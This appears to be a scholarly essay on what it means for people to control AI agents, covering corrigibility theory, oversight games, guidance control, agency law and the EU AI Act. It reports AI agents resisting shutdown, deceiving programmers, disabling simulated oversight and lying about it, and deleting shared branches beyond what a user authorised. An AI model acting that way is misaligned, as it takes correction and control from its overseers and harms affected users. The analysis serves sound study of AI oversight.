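In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue that almost any agent that maximises a fixed utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, has an incentive to resist correction. Whatever the function rewards, the agent can usually get more of it by continuing to run with its goals unchanged. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate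 its programmers, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, which includes ensuring that any new agents it creates are corrigible.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. In an invented example, a task is worth 10 to an agent, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.3. The agent can hide a problem so that nobody presses the button, or alarm the programmers so that the probability of a press rises to 0.9, but either action lowers the task's value to 9. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent can expect 7 from honesty and 9 from hiding the problem. If shutting down is worth 20, it can expect 13 from honesty and 18.9 from alarming the programmers. Only a shutdown reward between about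 6.7 and 10.2 removes both incentives.

Soares and colleagues therefore examine a scheme called utility indifference, which continually adjusts the reward for shutdown to equal what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. The agent then shuts down on request and has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. But it also has no incentive to keep the shutdown mechanism working. If it writes software for construction machinery, for example, it will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when the programmers press the button. Such an agent could also shut down on command and leave its sub-agents running.

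The scheme also gives the agent a strange reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The scheme then compensates the agent for each shutdown as if it had won 10, so the agent prefers building the arm to watching.

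Soares and colleagues did not find a design that met all their requirements, and they doubted that making an agent uncertain about its goals would be enough. An agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this problem only because it treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence that its action was bad. Uncertainty about how to achieve a mistaken goal does not make an agent treat the decision this way.

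Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this would avoid some of the dangerous incentives that other goals create and would provide tripwires for detecting dangerous capabilities. Such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but they argue that their proposal can overcome this problem.

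Today's agents are not explicit utility maximisers, so none of these theorems applies to them directly. A user who cancels a run in Claude Code also relies on the harness, which can stop the run whatever the model outputs. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to shut down, and that the difficulty begins when an agent is capable enough to interfere. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Because the instruction was extreme, the tests don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work, but they do show that some models can.

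Soares and colleagues think it unwise to rely on stronger barriers, because a sufficiently capable agent might find a way round limits that looked solid to its designers. For weaker agents, external barriers can ensure that people are able to stop them, whatever the agents' incentives. The more an agent can affect its own harness, monitors or sub-agents, the more people's ability to stop it depends on its cooperation.

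### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends it to a sequence of decisions. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action, and a control layer around it chooses whether to play (go ahead) or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
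| **Agent asks** | The proposed action runs | The human can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

If the human oversees while the agent plays, the human spends effort but changes nothing. Overman and Bayati rule out forced intervention to model settings where it is impossible or too expensive. Under the 2025 definition of control, the human has no control over a step that the agent plays, and depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

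Their main theorem gives conditions under which the agent can safely ask less often. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that the values of the two players can be written as

*V*(agent) = Φ + *A*

*V*(human) = Φ + *B*

Φ is a shared quantity that depends on both players' strategies, while *A* depends only on the human's strategy and *B* only on the agent's. If only the agent changes its strategy, *A* stays the same, so any gain for the agent comes from a rise in Φ. The theorem also assumes that *B* does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption. Therefore, if the switch does not make the agent worse off, it does not make the human worse off either.

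Both conditions are hard to meet. The first requires a single shared function to capture, in every state, exactly what either player gains or loses by changing strategy. The second excludes people who benefit from being asked questions in a way Φ does not reflect, such as a programmer who learns how the code works by answering them. The guarantee also covers only a change in one state while the human's strategy stays fixed, although a further result extends it to a series of such changes.

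The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards. The theorem is then almost trivial, since anything that benefits the agent also benefits the human, but building such an agent is difficult. Overman and Bayati also prove weaker results for agents that fall short of this. If the two players' values never differ by more than δ, the human is sure to gain only when the agent gains more than 2δ. If instead each player's reward contains a private component of at most κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can reduce the human's value by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the current one. With γ = 0.99, that limit is 400κ.

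The experiment tested the approach on 144 simulated tasks for agents that use tools, and the agent and the overseer received identical rewards. In one task, the agent had to give guests access to a smart lock when the user had not made clear who should get in or for how long. After training, the agent asked in an average of 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, while the overseer chose to oversee in 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones. This coordination is impressive, but the "human" was another language model, and the next step was always safe if the agent asked while the overseer was overseeing. The experiment therefore shows that two models can learn when oversight is worthwhile, but it assumes that the overseer never approves a bad action, which would mean *e* = 0 in the off-switch example.

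### Unused powers and stoppable damage

People can lose the ability to control AI systems if they don't use it. The 2025 report describes a passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee, or stop overseeing systems because they trust them. An efficient division of labour can encourage this. A human overseer who checked only 2.7% of safe steps, as Overman and Bayati's trained model did, would save a lot of effort but get little practice at spotting problems.

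Dependence on agents can make them hard to stop even when the off switch works. A company may be able to stop the agents that process its orders at any time, but if nobody remembers how to process an order by hand, stopping them means closing the business. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly argues that control can become difficult for a society long before shutdown becomes impossible.

Defenders can reply that only a practical power counts, and that a company that cannot afford to switch its agents off has lost control to that extent. I think this is the right reply, but it makes control hard to verify. An uneventful run looks the same whether the supervisor is alert or stopped reading months ago. The company therefore has to test its control occasionally, for example by planting an error to see who notices, or by working without the agents for a day.

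*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set and achieve goals, and rejects the focus on power over the system. Under this definition, a user who halts an agent halfway through restructuring a program prevents further changes but may still lack control, because they may be left with code that doesn't run and no idea how to finish it. However, this broader definition makes it harder to distinguish a loss of control from poor performance, since an agent that fails to fix a bug and reports the failure also leaves its user without what they wanted.

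An agent can also do damage while its user is able to stop it. In the branch deletion, the user may have been able to cancel the run at every moment, but that is little use if the command finishes before the user understands it. Control does not guarantee safety, just as a learner driver can scrape a wall before the instructor brakes. But if the ability to stop an agent is enough for control, people can claim to control an agent whose worst actions they could never have prevented.

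It is more useful to ask which of an agent's effects people control. They control an effect if they would notice it in time to prevent it, or could reverse it without too much effort or loss. By this standard, a user can control an agent's edits to files that the harness has backed up, but not a fast and permanent deletion in the same run, so the time it takes to stop the agent matters as much as whether there is a stop button.

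Damage that builds up slowly is harder to handle. Baum and colleagues note that when an agent's actions are harmful only in combination, people may recognise the pattern only afterwards. The user could have stopped any single action but had no reason to.

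## Control as responsiveness to human reasons and intentions

In the email example from Baum and colleagues, suppose the agent may decline meetings that the head of the research group would consider unimportant, and she can overrule it or switch it off at any time. Over a week it declines several requests, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier commitment. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so the refusals affect them disproportionately. She takes her duty to her students seriously and would reject this pattern if she saw it, even though the agent had authority for every refusal and she could have reversed any of them.

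On the third proposal, she lacked control because the agent's behaviour did not depend on her reasons. Permissions and stop buttons work only if someone notices a problem in time. She could forbid the agent to turn students away, but only once it occurred to her that it might. Her commitment to her students existed from the start and applies to situations that none of her rules mention.

A person with a button may also have very little influence. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. That person is present and causes something to happen, but may lack the information or options to affect what matters.

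### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were writing about autonomous weapons. Many governments had agreed that the use of force should remain under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took theirs from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who proposed in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have guidance control over it. This means that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and be the person's own.

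An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street may recognise a strong reason to help and still be unable to go outside, so the process behind their behaviour doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but not through a process of their own. By contrast, people who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin have made that method their own and are responsible for the outcome.

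Guidance control depends on how the process that produces an action would respond if the reasons were different, not on whether anyone could intervene. By this standard, people could control a machine they are not watching and could not stop in time, and could lack control over one they could stop at any moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

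### Tracking

A system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. In the branch deletion, one relevant consideration is whether anybody still needs a branch. An agent tracks it if both of these are true:

- If somebody still needed the branch, the agent would leave it alone.
- If nobody needed it, the agent would delete it.

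Without the second condition, an agent that never deleted anything would count as responsive.

The agent in Anthropic's log seems to fail this test. It chose which branches to delete by matching a pattern against their names, and a branch keeps its name when a colleague adds work to it. The agent would probably have issued the same command whether the branches were abandoned or in daily use. That would be a failure of tracking even if every branch it deleted had been abandoned.

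Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A good record in ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of tracking.

An agent has to track facts as well as the user's wishes. An agent that tries to keep useful branches may still delete one because it misread the date of the last change. If the user decides that the project is finished and everything can be deleted, the agent should stop trying to keep those branches.

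Tracking need not be perfect, and how reliable it must be depends on the machine's purpose. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond more reliably to signs of distress than one in a shop. People can also maintain control by changing the environment instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may remain under control on roads with separate cycle lanes. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell abandoned branches from active ones could work on a server that keeps deleted branches for a month.

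Reasons also differ in how far they are from the action. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, such as the reason to brake now, from distal ones, such as a driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A car can brake and merge flawlessly and still fail to track the driver's plan. Similarly, the email agent tracked clashes in the calendar but not its principal's commitment to teaching.

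### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to respond to anything at the moment of a crash. We still hold the driver responsible because we trace responsibility back to an earlier, sober decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to machines. They require that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold that person responsible for those effects.

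The same person must have both halves of this understanding. The paper describes programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this arrangement is both able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome. Tracing is meant to ensure that someone is, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards.

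The log entry doesn't show whether the branch deletion met the tracing condition. The developers may have known that the agent read vague requests broadly but expected users to check its work. The user may have accepted responsibility for the code but assumed the agent could reach only local branches. If both were true, tracing would fail. If the user knew that the agent could delete shared branches and might read the request as asking for that, tracing would hold, but tracking would still fail. Neither condition determines whether the law would treat the deletion as the user's own act.

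A system can meet both conditions and still behave badly. Suppose a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that the commander knows cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and the commander understands what it will do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this weapon is under meaningful human control.

### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

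To respond to people's reasons, an agent must interpret what they say, and more interpretation can leave people with less control over the result. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to the order "Please stop the car!" The last column of the table applies these distinctions to the branch request.

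| Kind of control | What the car does | What a coding agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Deletes every old branch, local or remote |
| **Implicit** | Stops at the first safe place | Leaves out branches that contain unfinished work |
| **Aligned** | Infers that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop | Infers that the user wants a shorter list and deletes only local branches |
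| **Delegated** | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it believes exercise would do the passenger good | Reorganises the code without a request, because it believes the team would benefit |

Yampolskiy holds that under delegated control the AI is in control and the human is not. He does not think keeping humans in charge is a solution either, because they give contradictory, ambiguous or malicious orders. He concludes that people can either let a machine control them or keep control themselves, but that neither option provides both control and safety. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* presents the two middle kinds of control as a trade-off, in which more freedom to interpret requests prevents some harm from literal obedience but makes the system harder to predict and therefore to control.

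The trade-off is less clear because predicting an agent's actions is different from predicting their effects. A user may not know which branches a careful agent will delete, but be confident that it won't delete any that a colleague needs. With a literal agent, the user may be able to predict the command but not how much work it will delete. If control is about effects on things people care about, the careful agent may be more controllable.

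Work on delegation offers a more direct reply to Yampolskiy. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as a transfer of authority with clear roles and boundaries, clarity of intent, and accountability. The principal also monitors the work, either continuously, periodically or when certain events occur, and adjusts the arrangement in response to what they find. A principal can therefore hand over many decisions while still setting the purpose and limits of the task and keeping the power to take it back. The car that drives to the gym has no task or limits from its passenger. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes delegated control in similar terms, as an agent deciding for itself what is best for someone in the long run. An employee who may book travel below a cost limit has far less freedom than such an agent.

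The dispute is therefore only partly about the meaning of a word. Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and leaves average cases for future work. In his worst case, the purpose and limits might formally remain in place, but the principal could no longer judge whether the agent was respecting them and so would not know when to take the task back. Tomašev and colleagues nearly agree about this extreme. They say that agents free to pursue any sub-goal without checks would need to be trusted with moral decisions, which people may never choose to permit. A user who can read a coding agent's results is much better able to judge when to take the task back.

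Aligned control has a different weakness, which is that the agent can misjudge what a person wants. If a passenger shouts "stop" after seeing a cyclist fall, the agent might drive on to a rest stop. An agent that tracks reasons should treat an order to stop as a strong reason in itself, even when it has a plausible theory of what the person wants. But *Position* warns that a model may follow people's preferences in ordinary use and still fail to yield to a stop signal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* maintains that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable. The two claims are compatible, because a model that is aligned only in ordinary use isn't perfectly aligned. An agent that behaves well in everyday tasks still needs to be tested on whether it stops when told to.

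### Setting down reasons beforehand

Human managers rarely give employees all their reasons in writing. A new employee learns what matters from professional training and from colleagues, and a manager who suspects a misunderstanding can ask "do you see why this matters" and correct the answer. Baum and colleagues argue that none of this works reliably for an AI agent, because it has no professional upbringing or inherited knowledge of the organisation, and a conversation that produces the right answer may not change how it behaves later. The principal therefore has to make her reasons explicit before the agent starts, in a form that the agent can follow and people can inspect.

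This argument is weaker for general norms than for local ones. Training on human writing exposes a model to the idea that unpublished manuscripts are confidential, but not to the fact that a particular team keeps its abandoned branches as a record of failed experiments. Recognising when a norm applies is also a problem. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models perform well on ready-made ethical examples but struggle to separate the morally relevant features of a situation from irrelevant detail.

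Their proposed document, the normative agenda, gives the purposes of the delegation, the boundaries of the agent's authority, and the triggers for handing a decision back to a human. It also sets out considerations, such as the principal's commitment to her students, for cases that the rules don't settle. These considerations distinguish an agenda from a list of permissions.

Considerations also allow for exceptions. The head of the research group may normally be happy for the agent to decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues do not think that adding more rules could anticipate every exception, because the same fact may support an action in one case and count against it in another. They ask the principal to write down what she can and to revise it, since she may discover a priority she hadn't thought to mention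 when she reviews the week's refusals.

The default rules for Claude Code, as the programmer Simon Willison reproduces them, illustrate the difference. Under the heading "soft_deny", they list deleting remote branches as a destructive action. Anyone can inspect this rule, and it covers the branch deletion exactly, but it doesn't give the reason for the restriction. As written, it treats a branch that everyone has forgotten the same as one that a colleague used this morning. An agenda would also include the aim of protecting other people's work.

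Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology. It must represent considerations as reasons that can outweigh one another, rather than as a closed list. People must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, including patterns across many actions, so a record with too many justifications for anyone to read would not qualify. Revisions must reach the agent reliably and soon enough to affect what it does next. They judge that current agents don't meet these requirements in any demanding sense, and conclude that companies should postpone high-risk uses that depend on meeting them.

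Baum and colleagues also offer an answer to the problem of tracing. Suppose the principal wrote a good agenda and reviewed the agent's work carefully, but the agent still leaked a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. They hold that she must answer for the leak by explaining and justifying what she did, even if she deserves no blame. Their reason is that she had the opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general, even if she couldn't have foreseen this one.

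An agenda can also create an illusion of control. A company could write an impressive agenda and schedule regular reviews without changing anything the agent does. To expose this, someone would have to test whether the agent would behave differently if the agenda were different.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of tracking requires an agent to follow the "relevant" human reasons but does not specify whose reasons those are. They may belong to designers or legislators as well as users. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic laws rather than its driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. People who agree on everything an agent did can therefore still disagree about whether it was under control, because they have different views about whose reasons it should have followed.

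In the branch deletion example, the user wanted a tidier list, a teammate might have wanted to keep unfinished work, and the company might have wanted a complete record. Baum and colleagues would look to the user's role. As a member of a team, the user has a reason to protect teammates' work, however the user feels about it. This explains how an agent can act for one person and still take others into account.

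However, it moves the view closer to the kind of control Yampolskiy warns about. The car that drives to the gym may also be responding to a reason its passenger really has. If control means following the reasons people ought to act on, an agent could override its user's express wishes and still count as under the user's control. Baum and colleagues limit this danger by having the principal write and revise the agenda herself. But their account of responsibility covers only a single human principal, and they leave cases with several principals, or an institution as principal, to further work.

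The tracking condition therefore doesn't rank the reasons of a user, a company and an outsider whose interests conflict. Someone must have the authority to decide whose reasons prevail, so here the view depends on the idea of granted authority that it was meant to improve on. It also helps to specify who has control. If a user asks an agent to destroy a rival's work and the agent does so, it is under the user's control but not the team's.

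### Measuring tracking, and the problem of luck

One way to measure tracking is to run an agent in pairs of situations that differ only in the relevant reason. Researchers could build pairs of code repositories that are identical except that, in one of each pair, a colleague added work to an old-looking branch yesterday. A simple score is

*T* = P(delete | abandoned) − P(delete | in use)

With invented numbers, an agent that decides by branch name might delete the branch 90% of the time in both versions, so *T* = 0. An agent that never deletes anything also scores 0. One that deletes 90% of abandoned branches and 5% of active ones scores 0.85. The husky example suggests a further test, in which researchers change something irrelevant, such as the branch's name, and check that the agent's behaviour stays the same.

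Such tests cover only the reasons the researchers thought of, but the view is attractive because human reasons extend to cases nobody thought of. A distal reason may also show up only over weeks of work, so pairs of short runs would miss the slow neglect of the students. Behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* examined 19 studies of properties related to loss of control, and none had high external validity, meaning good grounds to expect the results to hold in deployment.

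The same method helps with an agent that correctly guesses a wish its user never stated. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell an example about knowledge in which a viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players. The viewer returns, sees Federer win and switches off. Federer does go on to win this year's final, but the viewer doesn't know it, because the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

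Suppose an agent deletes only local branches, which is what the user wanted but did not say. The agent was tracking that wish if it inferred it from how the user had tidied up before, and would have acted differently given different habits. The user would see the same result if the agent's tool happened to list only local branches. In that case the agent was lucky, since it would have done the same for a user who wanted the remote branches deleted.

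Even when an agent can reliably guess what its user wants, acting on that guess may exceed its scope. It might correctly infer that the user wants the remote branches deleted too, and delete them although the user has no right to authorise it. Even if the user does have that right, acting without asking removes their chance to reconsider, which matters most when the deletion is permanent.

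## When the law treats an agent's act as its user's own

A colleague who loses unfinished work in the branch deletion may want to know only who must restore the work or pay for the loss, not how the agent understood its instructions. Under the fourth proposal, an agent's act is delegated if an identifiable person or organisation is legally responsible for it, and the agent is out of control if nobody is. The clearest case of lost control would be an agent that someone started anonymously on rented computers and then abandoned, and that keeps sending messages and spending money with no identifiable owner to sue.

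Outsiders can apply this test more easily than the other three. A supplier who receives an order from an agent can't see the agent's permissions, know whether anyone could have stopped it, or test which reasons it responds to. But the supplier can usually find out whose order it is. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, notes that protecting such third parties is a major but often overlooked goal of that law.

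The view also gives a company an incentive to choose a good agent and supervise it, because the company profits when the agent does well and pays when it does badly. That incentive would be weaker if companies could deny responsibility whenever their software caused trouble. Air Canada tried to do so after a chatbot on its website misled a customer. A Canadian tribunal swiftly dismissed the argument, according to Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, a guide from an Australian law firm.

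### Authority, ratification and the scope of employment

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from the main summary of American agency law, defines agency as a relationship that arises when a principal agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person consents. Control here means a right to direct the agent, even if the principal never uses it.

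Suppose a company's software is bought by an AI agent, which we'll treat for now as if it were a person. If a manager writes "renew our design software for a year", the agent has express actual authority to renew it. It also has implied authority to take the steps a renewal needs, such as logging in to the supplier's site and accepting the standard terms. A textbook from Open Casebook illustrates the limits of implied authority with a brake repair. The customer needn't authorise each turn of the socket wrench, but hasn't authorised the repairer to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

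An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the action. A vague request such as "Clean up old branches" may not specify which actions are authorised, but a court can ask what a reasonable programmer on that team would have taken it to mean. If the team always left the shared server to an administrator, the request probably gave no authority to delete anything there.

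Compaction makes the test harder to apply because it replaces the agent's earlier context with a summary. A reasonable person who had read only the summary might think a deletion was allowed, while one who remembered the user's original instructions would not. The rule assumes an agent with a human memory and does not specify which of these people a court should imagine.

Apparent authority protects outsiders from limits they couldn't have known about. Suppose the company tells a supplier that the agent places its orders, but privately caps each order at $5,000. If the agent orders $8,000 of software, the supplier can hold the company to the contract, because the supplier reasonably believed, based on what the company had said, that the agent had authority. If the supplier had relied only on the agent's own claim to have authority, the company would not be bound on this ground.

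A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards. Suppose the agent subscribes to a data service that nobody wanted, and the manager finds the charge, reads the terms and tells the team to keep using the service. This is ratification, which the American Law Institute defines as affirming an earlier act so that it takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. DeMott, in *Ratification*, calls the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory. The principal must know the material facts, and can ratify only what someone did, or claimed to do, as the principal's agent. Read strictly, the second requirement would prevent anyone from ratifying the act of a program that cannot legally be an agent. A court could avoid this result by treating the manager's decision to keep the service as the company's own acceptance of the supplier's offer.

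An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits while acting within the scope of employment, which includes doing assigned work badly. It does not include an independent course of conduct that the employee never meant to serve the employer. For example, the employer may have to pay if a programmer whose job is to tidy the company's code carelessly deletes another firm's files, but usually not if the programmer breaks into an ex-partner's email at the weekend.

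Suppose a coding agent abandons its task and uses the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. A human employee who did this would be acting outside the scope of their job, which lawyers call "a frolic of their own". But that rule depends on whom the employee meant to benefit, and it is unclear what would count as an agent's purpose if it has no bank account, no private life and no legal interests separate from its user's.

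### Where the comparison fails

An AI agent is not a legal person. As *Agents Aren't Agents* points out, it cannot make an agreement, own property or lose a professional licence. Developers can program it to behave dutifully, but this does not give it an enforceable duty. Nobody can recover damages from it, because it has no assets.

These gaps matter because agency law relies on human motives. A human agent has a reason to refuse a bribe, since the principal can sue and other clients may hear of it, but a lawsuit gives a model no such reason. *Agents Aren't Agents* also argues that no AI agent can give a user the undivided loyalty that the law expects. The company that trains the model, the one that hosts it and the developer who builds a product on it all set rules for its behaviour. The developer's instructions override the user's where safety requires it, because otherwise the agent would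 carry out even the user's illegal orders.

Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), is more positive about the comparison as a way to diagnose problems. Principals have always had to deal with agents who know more than they do, have discretion and may be disloyal, and software raises the same problems. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists and lawyers have both thought hard about how to get an agent to do what its principal wants and no more, but that computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with.

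### Holding the deployer responsible

One reply is that a court can still decide who is responsible by treating the software as an instrument and attributing its acts to the deployer, the person or organisation that puts it to work. Treated this way, the software no more needs to consent to its task or owe a duty of loyalty than a photocopier does. The Restatement already takes this approach to computer programs, and Mallesons advises companies to assume they will be liable for what their agents do.

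*Agents Aren't Agents* reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Its example is LitAI, a hypothetical company whose AI agents pitch authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent and must take full responsibility for what the software does. The software can't be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests before LitAI's.

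This reply gives a good account of who should pay, but it makes the deployer responsible for more than a principal usually is. A principal is generally not liable for a human agent who acts outside both actual and apparent authority. A company may find it harder to use that defence when its software exceeds its authority, because the company's own tool did the damage. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, a guide from an American law firm, adds that there is no independent legal actor to share the liability. American courts have not yet settled how far the ordinary doctrines apply.

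It can also be unclear who the deployer is. When a programmer uses a company's account to run an agent built by one firm on a model trained by another, all four parties have some influence over the result. Providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability or send disputes to arbitration, so the user may bear losses that only the provider could have prevented.

### Permission to enter someone else's system

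Users cannot give an agent permissions that the users don't have. A gym member can ask a friend to fetch a bag from a locker, but the gym can still refuse to let the friend in. Similarly, Venable points out that an agent can act with its user's full authority and still have no right to enter the system it is using.

This is the issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The AI company Perplexity makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon when a user tells it to. As National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains, the browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and Perplexity chose not to use a signal that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

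Amazon sued in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The trial judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and barred the assistant from the site. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that she saw strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, soon put the order on hold, then overturned it on 4 August.

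The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, not that a customer's permission was enough. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the customer accessed the site, with the assistant's help. The assistant could not have gained access either, because the statute applies to persons and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for using an AI assistant.

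The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating a new legal regime for agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort. National Law Review suggests a court might decide differently if the provider's own servers connected to the site, if the provider controlled the login details, or if the agent acted without a specific instruction from the user. The last condition matters for long unattended runs, where it is harder to treat each website visit as the user's own act.

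The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, who may now be the ones Amazon can sue. In his view, websites need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, but if every site could bar agents by contract, people might break the rules by failing to check them.

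On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, just after blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent broke conditions they had agreed to.

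In the latest ruling, a federal judge narrowed Amazon's amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. If the assistant connects to Amazon differently on those devices, then under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the user could be responsible for access from a laptop and Perplexity for access from a phone, even if the user typed the same request into both.

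### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act regulates control itself, not the attribution of acts after the event. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
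- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

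The article applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that tidies a code repository would not normally qualify, but the same agent probably would if a company used it to rank job applicants. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products.

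Article 14 resembles the second proposal, which requires that people be able to observe, correct and stop an agent. The article is stricter in requiring the system to stop in a safe state, so a button that halted an agent halfway through a bank transfer might not be enough. But it sets no general time limit for stopping.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can bear the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

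One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but an indicator in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the indicator showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who were formally in charge but working with misleading information.

A company could do the same to an employee who supervises an agent. Suppose an agent proposes 400 refunds an hour and a clerk has to approve each one. The clerk has nine seconds per refund, too little time to open the customer's file, and approves nearly all of them. When the agent refunds a fraudster, the clerk is on record as having authorised the payment, so the company can blame the clerk, who had no real chance to judge it. This arrangement would fail the tracing condition if nobody both understood what the agent could do and accepted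 responsibility for it.

Even a correct finding of legal responsibility therefore does not prove that the user controlled the agent. A company can be liable under apparent authority for an order it had expressly forbidden. Under ratification, if the agent bought the data service on Monday and the manager accepted the purchase on Friday, the company is bound as though it had authorised the purchase from the start. The manager's acceptance does not affect whether anyone could have prevented the purchase on Monday.

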